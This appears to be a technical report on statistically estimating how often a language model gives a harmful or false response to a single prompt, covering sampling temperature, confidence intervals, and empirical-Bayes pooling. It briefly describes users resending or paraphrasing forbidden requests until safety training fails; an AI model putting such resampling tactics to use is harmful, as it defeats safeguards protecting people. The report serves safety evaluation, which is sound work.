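# Estimating rare failure probabilities for individual prompts from few model samples

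## What a prompt's failure probability is

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write responses to pieces of text called prompts. Developers train them to refuse dangerous requests and avoid stating falsehoods, and for many prompts the training works nearly every time. But a model that answers a prompt safely in ten tries may still give a harmful answer once in ten thousand tries, and an evaluator who has seen only those ten answers cannot tell it from a model that fails far less often.

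With enough samples, a prompt's failure probability can be estimated directly, but this takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests, so they had to generate and score more than three million responses for every model they tested. The methods in this report try to estimate the same kind of probability from a few hundred responses per prompt, or from ten. Most of them are older than language models and come from survey statistics, reliability engineering and the simulation of rare physical events.

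### Why the same prompt gets different responses

A model writes in tokens, pieces of text that average about 3.5 English characters for Claude, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one and draws a token at random according to these probabilities. It then adds the token to the text, and the model computes new scores for the longer text. A 300-token response is the result of 300 draws, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. Early draws can matter a great deal because every later score depends on them. If the response to a dangerous request happens to open with "Sure", the model has to continue from that word.

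The temperature setting controls how random the draws are. As Pozo Ramos explains in *temperature*, the software divides every score by the temperature before converting scores to probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens and a high one spreads it out. This can greatly change the probability of a rare event. Suppose only two opening tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins compliance, and the refusal token scores 7 points higher. At temperature T, the compliance token has probability 1/(1 + e^(7/T)). That is about 9 in 10,000 at T = 1 and about 8 in 10 million at T = 0.5, so halving the temperature makes the compliance token about a thousand times less likely.

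At temperature 0 the software always takes the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. Developers have long preferred to sample for open-ended writing because greedy text can be bland or repetitive, as *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) notes. Temperature 0 also does not guarantee a repeatable answer. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0, which produced 80 different texts. All the runs agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The outputs differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on its workload. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the resulting rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.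 Once the engineers made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

### The definition

Take a prompt, number i in some collection. A failure is a response that a stated rule counts as bad, for example because it is harmful or false, and the judge is whoever or whatever applies the rule: a person, a program or another model. The prompt's failure probability, p_i, is the chance that one fresh response to it is a failure. In symbols, let h(x) equal 1 if the judge labels response x a failure and 0 if not. Then

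p_i = sum over all possible responses x of P(x | prompt i) × h(x).

Angell and colleagues define "query-risk" this way, and Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) call the same quantity "latent failure probability" in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. The sum must be estimated because there are too many possible responses to compute it directly.

The failure probability p_i depends on the prompt, the model, the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's text), the sampling settings and the judge.

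Studies disagree about how temperature affects failure rates. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) drew 100 responses per prompt from one model at each temperature and found failures in 5.5% of responses at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four other models on 876 harmful prompts and found the lowest compliance rate, 3.0%, at temperature 1.0, perhaps because the text had become too incoherent to engage with the request. The disagreement may come from the different models and prompts, but it may also come from different rules for what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026), which uses the same testing method as the first paper, counts gibberish as a failure, whereas Larsen's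 judges sorted responses only into refusal, partial help and compliance. Even under one rule, the choice of judge matters, and labelling errors are discussed later.

An evaluator outside the company that runs the model does not control all of these conditions. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any request with a non-default temperature, so outsiders can measure p_i only at the setting Anthropic has chosen. Some conditions also change while the request stays the same. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that omits the "effort" setting, which governs how much the model reasons before it answers, runs at high effort on Claude Opus 5 and at medium effort on Claude Opus 5.5. The newer model also has an additional safety classifier, for biology, which can decline a request. A p_i measured on one model is therefore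 at best weak evidence of p_i on the other.

A prompt's failure probability applies only to its exact wording. Angell and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 model had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of 25 paraphrases, the estimate was 0.19.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Evaluations often report a single "failure rate", which readers can take to mean the failure probability p_i of one prompt, the average of p_i over a set of prompts, or the share of prompts in the set that can fail at all.

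A set's average failure probability can differ greatly from the probabilities of its individual prompts, as two hypothetical sets of 1,000 prompts show. In the even set, every prompt has a failure probability of 0.001. In the uneven set, 998 prompts never fail and two fail half the time. The average is 0.001 in both. An evaluator who draws five responses per prompt should expect five failures among 5,000 responses from either set, so the two reports would look much the same.

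| | Even set | Lumpy set |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure probability | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Highest p_i | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Share of prompts that can fail | 100% | 0.2% |
| Chance of a failure in ten tries at the worst prompt | 1% | 99.9% |

A developer should respond to the two sets differently. The lumpy set needs a fix for two prompts, or for whatever they have in common, while the even set has no bad prompt to find. If a user resends one forbidden request until it works, the number of tries depends on that request's p_i, and in the lumpy set either of the two bad prompts would work almost at once. A developer can use the average to forecast how many failures a day's traffic will contain, provided that the traffic resembles the set.

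A useful measure of the share of prompts that can fail needs a threshold, such as p_i above one in a million. The conversion from scores to probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so under unrestricted sampling at any temperature above 0, almost every prompt can fail in principle, even if the probability is too small to matter. (Some systems discard all but the most likely tokens before drawing, which makes a true zero possible.) Many evaluations instead report the share of prompts that failed at least once in the responses drawn, which grows with the number of draws. When Broadwater and Broadwater tested the model Qwen 2.5 7B, going from 5 to 150 responses per prompt left the average failure rate at 7.5%, but the number of prompts seen to fail rose from 771 to 1,554 out of 5,694.

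### What scale does to small probabilities

If one response fails with probability p, it is acceptable with probability 1 − p, and N independent responses are all acceptable with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of at least one failure in N uses is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Failure probability p | 10 uses | 10,000 uses | 1 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
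| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.001% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.00001% | 0.01% | 1% |

The column for ten uses is roughly what an evaluator sees, and the column for a million is closer to a popular product's daily use. A failure with probability 10⁻⁶ will almost certainly not show up in ten uses, but it is more likely than not to occur at least once in a million. To keep the chance of any failure in a million uses down to 1%, p has to be about 10⁻⁸.

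The expected number of failures in N queries is N × p. When N × p is far below 1, it nearly equals the chance of at least one failure, and people use the two interchangeably. They differ more as N × p approaches 1. Angell and colleagues use the approximation for a million queries at 10⁻⁶ and get 1, which is the expected count. The chance of at least one failure is 63%, because some sets of a million queries produce no failures and others produce two or three.

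Real traffic mixes many prompts, so the expected number of failures is the number of uses times the average failure probability, with each prompt weighted by how often people send it. OpenAI confirmed in 2025 that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to TechRound. At 2.5 billion prompts, an average failure probability of one in a million would mean 2,500 expected failures a day.

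All of this treats responses as independent draws. Broadwater calls that a practical approximation, since responses from one service may share server conditions that affect them in the same way. This dependence doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it can make failures cluster, and error margins that assume independence may then be too narrow.

### Some statistical vocabulary

The simplest estimate of p_i is the frequency estimate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of responses. We use it to introduce the terms that the later methods need.

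The bias of an estimation method is its average error over many repetitions. The frequency estimate has no bias. If an evaluator draws ten responses and always adds one to the failure count before dividing by ten, the bias is 0.1, because every estimate is 0.1 higher than the frequency estimate.

Variance measures how much the estimates scatter from one repetition to the next. Suppose the true p_i is 0.001 and the evaluator draws ten responses. About 99 times in 100, they contain no failure and the estimate is 0. Otherwise, the estimate is 0.1 or more, at least a hundred times too high. These estimates average out to exactly 0.001, so the method is unbiased, but no single estimate is any good. This is normal when failures are rare and samples are small, and several of the methods described later introduce a little bias to greatly reduce the variance.

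A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a procedure whose ranges contain the true value in at least 95% of repetitions. Ten failures in 10,000 responses give an estimate of 0.001, and the standard Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.0005 to 0.0018. Even with 10,000 responses, the upper limit is nearly four times the lower one. Angell and colleagues use the same example, but their upper limit has the wrong exponent.

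A prior expresses, as probabilities, what the evaluator believes about p_i before seeing any responses to the prompt. Suppose experience with similar prompts suggests that one in ten is leaky, failing 20% of the time, and the rest are solid, failing 0.1% of the time. The prior probability that a new prompt is leaky is then 10%.

The posterior is the evaluator's belief after seeing the responses. Suppose the new prompt yields ten safe responses. A leaky prompt would do that with probability 0.8¹⁰, about 11%, and a solid one with probability 0.999¹⁰, about 99%. Multiplying each by its prior gives 0.011 for leaky and 0.891 for solid, so the posterior probability that the prompt is leaky is 0.011/(0.011 + 0.891), or 1.2%. The evaluator's expected failure rate for the prompt falls from about 2% to about 0.3%. Unlike a confidence interval, a posterior gives probabilities for this particular prompt's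 failure rate, but its accuracy depends on the prior. If experience had suggested that half of such prompts were leaky, the same ten responses would have given a posterior probability of about 10% that this one is leaky.

### What an estimate can rest on

Ten responses give very little information about a failure rate of one in ten thousand, so an evaluator who wants more than a loose upper limit needs other evidence too. The prompt's own responses are still the most direct evidence and require the fewest assumptions. Responses to other prompts show how widely failure probabilities vary, and therefore how far to trust one prompt's count. The evaluator can also predict a prompt's failure probability from the record of prompts that share its known features, such as topic or wording. Another method is to sample from a version of the model altered to fail often, then reweight the failures to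 estimate their probability in the original. Continuing half-written responses shows which openings tend to lead to failure, so the evaluator can sample more from those. Finally, the evaluator can use trends among failures common enough to measure to forecast rarer ones, provided the trends continue.

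## Counting failures in repeated samples of one prompt

If k of a prompt's n responses are failures, the frequency estimate of its failure probability is k/n. Counting requires no data from other prompts and no access to the model's weights. If the responses are independent, the binomial distribution describes the estimate's errors exactly. But counting requires a great many responses when failures are rare.

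### How many responses an estimate needs

If an evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times with n responses each, the estimates would scatter around p with a standard deviation, called the standard error, of √(p(1 − p)/n). An error of 0.001 hardly matters for a prompt that fails 30% of the time, but it is ten times the true value for a prompt that fails once in 10,000 tries. For rare failures it makes more sense to divide the standard error by p, which gives the relative standard error:

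√((1 − p)/(np)).

When p is small, the relative standard error is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. Precision therefore depends on the number of failures and hardly at all on the number of safe responses. The relative standard error is 10% with 100 expected failures and 50% with four. At p = 10⁻⁴, an expected 100 failures needs about a million responses. With only 20 responses, the standard error is about 22 times p itself.

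A 95% margin of error extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so reducing it to a given size takes 3.84 times as many responses as reducing the standard error to that size. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (McGrath and Burke, 2021) gives the sample sizes for probabilities down to one in a million, and the last two columns below are taken from it.

| Failure probability p | Relative standard error of 10% | 95% margin of ±10% of p | 95% margin of ±50% of p |
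|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 3,500 | 140 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 38,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 380,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 3.8 million | 150,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 million | 380 million | 15 million |

McGrath and Burke recommend margins of error between 10% and 50% of p, and they show that a fixed absolute margin can fail when p is small. About 600 responses are enough to estimate a proportion near one half to within 4 percentage points, which is adequate for an opinion poll. But at p = 0.001, the usual 95% interval from 600 responses contains the true value only 45% of the time, and at p = 10⁻⁴ only 6% of the time. These are the chances that 600 responses include any failure at all, because the usual formula gives a zero-width interval at zero when no failure appears.

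These formulas require a guess at p before sampling starts. An evaluator without a good guess can instead sample until a set number of failures appear. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (Bai and Lam, 2023) analyses this design alongside the usual one with a fixed number of samples. Waiting for 30 failures gives a relative standard error of about 18% whatever p is. But at p = 10⁻⁴ this takes 300,000 responses on average, and on a prompt that practically never fails, sampling would effectively never end.

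### What zero failures can rule out

With a well-trained model, many prompts will produce no failures in the sample, so the frequency estimate will be exactly zero. This can happen even in large samples. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the example of an event with probability 0.005, which has about a 0.7% chance of never occurring in 1,000 trials.

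Zero failures still rule out high values of p. If a prompt failed 20% of the time, 20 safe responses in a row would have a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, so the evaluator can fairly dismiss that value. At a failure probability of 10%, the same run would have a probability of 12%, which is not surprising enough to dismiss. The 95% upper bound U is the value at which a clean run has a probability of exactly 5%:

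(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 20, the bound is 13.9%. Twenty safe responses are thus compatible with a prompt that fails one time in eight.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so U is close to 2.996/n for all but the smallest samples. People round this to 3/n and call it the rule of three. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives the general version, −ln(α)/n for a confidence level of 1 − α, which is 4.6/n for 99% confidence. The rule became popular in medicine, where a small trial often records no case of a serious complication. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits the classic discussion to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that observing no events does not mean there is no risk.

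| Safe responses, no failures | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.2% | 100% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.02995% | 0.03% |

The first row is relevant to current practice because Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt for a stable verdict on whether a model refuses, and reports 95% agreement with three. Three responses may well be enough to classify a model's usual behaviour on a prompt, but three refusals do not rule out that the model complies with that prompt more often than it refuses.

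The number of responses per prompt can also differ within one study. In a comparison of four models, Broadwater drew 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8, reasoning that failures are more frequent at higher temperatures and so take fewer samples to detect. If none of the responses fail, the upper bound on the prompt's failure probability is 3% at temperature 0 and 14% at 0.8, so the shares of prompts with no observed failure are not directly comparable between the two temperatures.

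Solving the formula for the number of responses shows how many clean responses are needed to lower the bound to a target. A target of 1% takes 299, 0.1% takes 2,995, and 0.01% takes 29,956. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the 2,995 figure for a detector of AI-written text, where the failures are false alarms on human-written documents.

A prompt's failure probability must be far below the target for it to pass such a test reliably. With a target of 1%, a prompt that fails 0.5% of the time produces 299 responses without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, its failure probability must be no more than about a sixtieth of the target. A prompt that fails the test may therefore still have a failure probability below the target, so the evaluator will often want to keep sampling.

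An evaluator may continue sampling after a failure only if the plan provided for it. An evaluator who decides in advance to tolerate one failure needs about 4,740 responses for a bound of 0.001. Suppose instead that the evaluator plans 2,995 responses and extends the run to 4,740 only after seeing one failure. Under this procedure, a prompt with a failure probability of exactly 0.001 passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it has two chances to pass. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* notes that stopping rules that depend on the outcomes need intervals designed for sequential sampling.

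The responses must also be separate draws. If a server cached its answers and returned each one twice, 20 safe responses would contain only ten draws, and the correct bound would be 25.9%. In an earlier calibration run, Broadwater checked that every combination of prompt and temperature had 100 separate generations.

Comparing two candidate values of p also shows how little a clean run reveals about rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does this for benchmarks, but the arithmetic also works for repeated responses to one prompt. Suppose p is either 10⁻⁴ or 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the evaluator sees 520 responses without a failure. This result is 97% as likely under the higher value as under the lower one, so it barely favours the lower value. A single failure among the 520 would be almost twice as likely under the higher value. A clean run would need about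 46,000 responses to favour the lower value by a factor of ten. When the two values are 0.01 and 0.005, Kaur finds that 458 responses are enough.

### Intervals for no failures and for one failure

Evaluators often report a two-sided interval. Four methods are in common use, and they disagree most when failures are few.

The normal interval is k/n plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with k/n standing in for the unknown p in the standard error. The Wilson interval starts from the same bell-curve approximation but computes the standard error separately for each candidate p, and it keeps every p that lies within 1.96 of those standard errors from k/n. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It drops a candidate p if that p would produce so few failures, or so many, less than 2.5% of the time. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian: it starts from a prior that puts extra weight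 near 0 and 1 and reports the middle 95% of the posterior. (With no failures, the usual convention sets its lower limit to zero.)

| 95% interval | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 to 0 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0 to 0 | −0.10% to 0.30% |
| Wilson | 0 to 16.1% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0 to 0.38% | 0.02% to 0.56% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 16.8% | 0.1% to 24.9% | 0 to 0.37% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
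| Jeffreys | 0 to 11.7% | 0.5% to 21.1% | 0 to 0.25% | 0.01% to 0.47% |

The Clopper–Pearson upper limit for 0 of 20 is 16.8% here, compared with 13.9% in the previous table, because a two-sided interval assigns half of its 5% error allowance to the lower limit. With no failures, the lower limit is zero, and p can't be below zero, so that half is unused. The one-sided bound is the right choice for a claim that p is below some value.

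The normal interval is unusable in this range. With no failures in 20 responses, it has zero width, as if the prompt were certain to be safe, and with one failure it includes negative probabilities. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), which argues against normal approximations in language-model evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points, reports both faults in results from a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. In its simulations with 100 data points, nominal 95% normal intervals had a coverage of 92.5%, meaning that they contained the true value in 92.5% of repetitions. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed data, also did badly. The bootstrap cannot help when no failures are observed, because every resample contains only safe responses.

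Bowyer and colleagues measured the 92.5% coverage on true probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so only about one in a hundred was below 1%. The normal interval's coverage is much lower when failures are rare. It is about 87% when the expected number of failures is five and about 63% when it is one. Most of the intervals that miss are too low, which makes the prompt look safer than it is.

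The same feature of the simulations limits what they can show about the alternatives. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, over Clopper–Pearson, which they consider wider than necessary. Bai and Lam, who studied rare events, agree that Wilson usually performs well but note that its coverage is not guaranteed, and they recommend the exact interval when the stated confidence level must hold. For example, if a prompt fails 1.7 times in 10,000 and we sample 1,000 responses, a single failure puts the lower Wilson limit above the true value, so the interval misses it. This happens about 16% of the time, so the coverage is about 84%.

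For a safety claim, an error that overstates the risk is harmless. With zero or one failure, the upper limit of the two-sided Wilson interval is about as high as the exact one or slightly higher. But after 20 clean responses, the one-sided 95% Wilson limit is 11.9% and the Jeffreys limit is 11.7%, both too low compared with the exact bound of 13.9%. A prompt that fails 12% of the time produces 20 clean responses in 8% of attempts, and the Jeffreys interval then excludes the true failure rate.

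Bayesian intervals can be shorter because the prior adds information, but this helps only if the information is right. After 20 clean responses, the Jeffreys prior gives an estimate of (k + ½)/(n + 1), or 2.4%, and the uniform prior gives 4.5%. For a prompt whose true failure probability is 10⁻⁴, both are more than 200 times too high. A uniform prior assumes that half of all prompts fail more often than not, which is implausible for a safety-trained model. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) instead uses a prior to adjust the Clopper–Pearson interval so that its coverage averages 95% over the values of p that the user expects. If the user expects p to be near zero and it is, the adjusted interval is shorter than the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals and has better coverage. If the expectation is wrong, its coverage can be poor.

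The choice of interval matters less when there are more failures. McGrath and Burke compared four intervals, including the normal, Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, and found that they perform similarly when the sample is large enough for a margin of error of half the failure probability p, which takes about 15 expected failures.

### Two large counting studies

In the study described earlier, Angell and colleagues took their 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful questions, and added no jailbreak (special wording meant to defeat a model's safety training). They drew the 10,000 responses per request from each of five open-weight models at temperature 1.0. A judge model scored every response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. They also took one greedy response per request for comparison.

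| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the single greedy response was harmful for five of the 313 requests, while repeated sampling produced at least one harmful response for nearly three quarters of the 313. Part of this increase comes from switching from greedy decoding to sampling at temperature 1.0, not from drawing more responses. Judging errors can also inflate the right-hand column, because one response in 10,000 wrongly labeled harmful is enough to add a request to it.

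With few responses per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 responses per request it gave them to more. Broadwater also reports that repeated sampling changes how models compare.

Such a reversal doesn't necessarily mean the early ranking was wrong. Suppose model A fails 10% of the time on 20 prompts, while model B fails 10% of the time on five prompts and 0.1% of the time on another 200. Neither model fails on any other prompt. After ten responses per prompt, the expected number of prompts with at least one failure is about 13 for A and five for B. After 1,000 responses per prompt, it is about 20 for A and 131 for B. Model B now looks far worse, but if users send all the prompts equally often, A still produces almost three times as many failures. The number of prompts with at least one failure matters most to someone worried about users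 who resend a request until the model fails.

Broadwater and Broadwater's comparison of 5 and 150 responses, mentioned earlier, instead aimed to find out what a typical small evaluation misses. Its 5,694 prompts came from AIRBench, a benchmark built around risk categories in regulations and company policies. The researchers tested two models at temperature 0.2 and collected the 150 responses in a second, independent run.

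| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate, 5 responses per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Average failure rate, 150 responses per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure in 5 responses | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure in 150 responses | 1,554 | 290 |

Five responses per prompt were plenty for the average, because all the prompts contribute to it. The shallow run contained 28,470 responses per model, which puts the standard error of Qwen's average at no more than 0.16 percentage points. For individual prompts, five responses were far too few. Of the 4,923 prompts on which Qwen did not fail in the first run, 790 produced a failure in the second. Even 150 responses leave a lot open: 4,140 prompts showed no failure in the deep run, and the 95% upper bound for any one of them is still 2%. (A bound that has to hold for all of them at once must be higher, as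 a later section explains.)

A minority of prompts must account for most of Qwen's failures. If every prompt had failed 7.5% of the time, five responses per prompt would have produced at least one failure for about 1,840 prompts, and 150 responses per prompt would have done so for all 5,694. The actual numbers were far lower.

### Why the highest observed rate is usually too high

In a large evaluation, the prompt with the most failures usually has a true failure probability lower than its observed failure frequency, even though that frequency is an unbiased estimate for every prompt.

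If 1,000 prompts each fail 1% of the time and we sample 20 responses per prompt, most prompts will show no failures, about 165 will show one, and around 17 will show two or more. There is a 63% chance that at least one prompt will show three or more. The prompt with the most failures will therefore have an observed rate of 10% or 15%, occasionally higher, even though its true rate is 1% like all the others. It ranks first by chance, and its expected failure rate in a new sample is still 1%.

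Confidence intervals don't correct for this. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 1.2% to 31.7% for two failures in 20 samples and 3.2% to 37.9% for three, so both exclude the true value of 1%. The 95% guarantee applies to a prompt that the evaluator chose before seeing the counts, and it no longer holds if the evaluator picks the prompt because of its count.

For any set of prompts, the highest observed failure rate, averaged over many repetitions, is at least as large as the highest true p. The prompt with the highest observed rate can't have a true p above that maximum, so its observed rate tends to be too high. The size of the error depends on how large the noise is relative to the real differences between prompts. If one prompt fails half the time and the others almost never do, 20 responses per prompt will identify it and estimate its p fairly well. If the prompts have similar failure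 probabilities and the samples are small, the ranking is mostly due to chance.

Broadwater and Broadwater report that, in the AIRBench data, seven of the 771 prompts on which Qwen failed in the five-response run produced no failures in the 150-response run. For Gemma, eight of 84 did the same. A prompt that fails once in five responses has an observed failure rate of 20%, while 150 responses without a failure put the upper bound on the rate at 2%. A few such cases are expected when thousands of prompts have small failure probabilities. Among 3,000 prompts that each fail once in 1,000 tries on average, about 15 would show a failure within five responses, and about 13 of those would then produce none in 150 responses.

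The remedy is to draw new responses for the selected prompt and report only the new count. Angell and colleagues did something close to this for their paraphrase experiment, where they reported the highest of 25 estimates for each request. The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but they also sampled directly from the unmodified model on the paraphrases with the highest estimates, and harmful responses did appear after fewer draws. Some of the reported values may still be inflated, though luck in the selection is unlikely to explain a rise from about one in a million to 0.19.

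If the evaluator can't sample new responses, they can instead pull extreme estimates towards the group average, as the next section describes.

### What counting does better than modelling

The other methods in this report need fewer responses because they make more assumptions, for example that a prompt resembles its neighbours or that a trend continues. Counting assumes only that the responses are independent draws under fixed conditions, and the exact interval then has at least its stated coverage for every p and n. If one prompt in a group behaves unlike the others, a method that uses data from the whole group will tend to move that prompt's estimate in the wrong direction, but the prompt's own count is unaffected.

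Counting also works through an ordinary chat interface. The importance sampling that Angell and colleagues developed needs the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models. Bai and Lam argue that methods for speeding up rare-event estimation have guarantees only when someone understands the system well enough to design them properly, which is often not the case for systems as complicated as self-driving cars. If computing power is available, plain counting may be the safer choice.

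Counting also needs few responses when failures are common. At p = 0.1, 900 responses give a relative standard error of 10%, and at p = 0.5, 100 are enough. An evaluator can therefore count first and use other methods only for prompts with few failures or none. Each failure counted is an actual response from the unmodified model, which a person can read to check the label and look for the cause.

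Researchers can also use failure frequencies from thousands of responses to check estimates from methods that need less computation, as Angell and colleagues did with their 10,000-response counts. At p = 10⁻⁴, however, 10,000 responses contain one failure on average, so the relative standard error is 100%. The researchers had to exclude requests with no observed failure from the comparison. They acknowledge that the counts are less reliable at very low probabilities, which is where a method that needs less computation would be most useful.

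## Partial pooling across prompts

Twenty safe responses to one prompt are compatible with any failure probability up to 13.9%. But an evaluation usually covers hundreds of prompts, and the failure counts for the other prompts show which values in that range are common. If nearly all of them have failure probabilities below 1%, a prompt with 20 safe responses probably does too. Partial pooling estimates each prompt's failure probability by combining its own count with the spread of failure probabilities across the set.

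Partial pooling lies between two simpler policies. With no pooling, the evaluator estimates each prompt from its own responses alone, as in the previous section. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayesian version of this. It gives every prompt its own fixed prior and updates each one separately, so a failure on one prompt has no effect on the estimate for another. With full pooling, the evaluator assigns the set's average failure rate to every prompt, which is right only if all prompts fail equally often. In real sets, they rarely do. When Broadwater drew three responses per prompt at temperature 0, several prompts failed all three times and most never failed.

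### The beta-binomial model

The standard model for partial pooling has two steps. Each prompt's failure probability p_i is a random draw from a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The number of failures in n responses then follows the binomial distribution with that p_i:

p_i ~ Beta(a, b), and k_i ~ Binomial(n, p_i).

The height of the beta curve at p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). If a is below 1 and b is above 1, the curve is highest near zero and has a long tail to the right. It can then describe a set in which most prompts almost never fail and a few fail often.

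Suppose a prompt fails k times in n responses. To get the posterior, the evaluator multiplies the prior curve by the probability of that result, which is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k). The exponents add, so the posterior is another beta distribution, Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and its mean is

(a + k)/(a + b + n).

The prior therefore has the same effect as a + b earlier responses of which a were failures (neither needs to be a whole number). The formula is a weighted average of the prompt's observed rate k/n and the prior mean, with a weight of n/(a + b + n) on the observed rate. Statisticians call a + b the concentration. A high concentration means prompts differ little in their failure rates, and it pulls every estimate strongly towards the prior mean.

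Two priors with the same mean of 1% can give different results. With Beta(0.1, 9.9), which has a concentration of 10, the prompt's own rate gets two thirds of the weight after 20 responses. With Beta(0.02, 1.98), which has a concentration of 2, it gets 91%.

| After 20 responses | No pooling | Beta(0.1, 9.9) | Beta(0.02, 1.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate, no failures | 0% | 0.33% | 0.09% |
| 95% upper limit, no failures | 13.9% | 1.95% | 0.21% |
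| Estimate, one failure | 5% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| 95% upper limit, one failure | 21.6% | 10.4% | 13.5% |

Under each prior, the failure probability has a 95% posterior probability of being below the upper limit. Of the two priors, Beta(0.02, 1.98) gives the lower estimate after no failures and the higher estimate after a single failure. It describes a set in which the failures come from very few prompts, so a prompt that has failed once is probably one of those few prompts.

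After 20 safe responses, the upper limit falls from 13.9% to 1.95% or 0.21%, depending on the prior. The prompt's own data are the same in all three columns, so the whole reduction comes from the other prompts and the assumed beta shape.

Pooling makes estimates more accurate on average when the prior is right. If failure probabilities follow Beta(0.1, 9.9) and each prompt has 20 responses, the root-mean-square error is 1.7 percentage points for the posterior mean, compared with 2.1 for the frequency estimate and 3.0 for the set's average.

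Pooling also corrects the inflated failure rates at the top of a ranking. In the earlier example, 1,000 prompts all fail 1% of the time, and the unluckiest fails in three of its 20 samples. The failure counts vary only by chance, so an evaluator who estimates the prior from them will usually get a very high concentration. The estimate for the unluckiest prompt then falls from 15% to near 1%.

### Estimating the prior

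The evaluator can learn a and b from how failures cluster. With 1,000 prompts, 20 responses each and an average failure probability of 1%, the expected total is 200 failures, however much the probability varies between prompts. If every prompt has the same failure probability, about 182 prompts will have at least one failure. Under Beta(0.1, 9.9) about 107 will, and under Beta(0.02, 1.98) only about 52 will, averaging nearly four failures each.

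This approach, estimating the prior from the same data that it will help to interpret, is called empirical Bayes. It goes back to Robbins, in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (1956), who showed that a statistician facing the same problem many times can sometimes do without the prior altogether. For binomial counts, his formula gives the average failure probability of the prompts that had no failures in their first n − 1 responses:

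(1/n) × (share of prompts with exactly one failure in n) / (share with none in the first n − 1).

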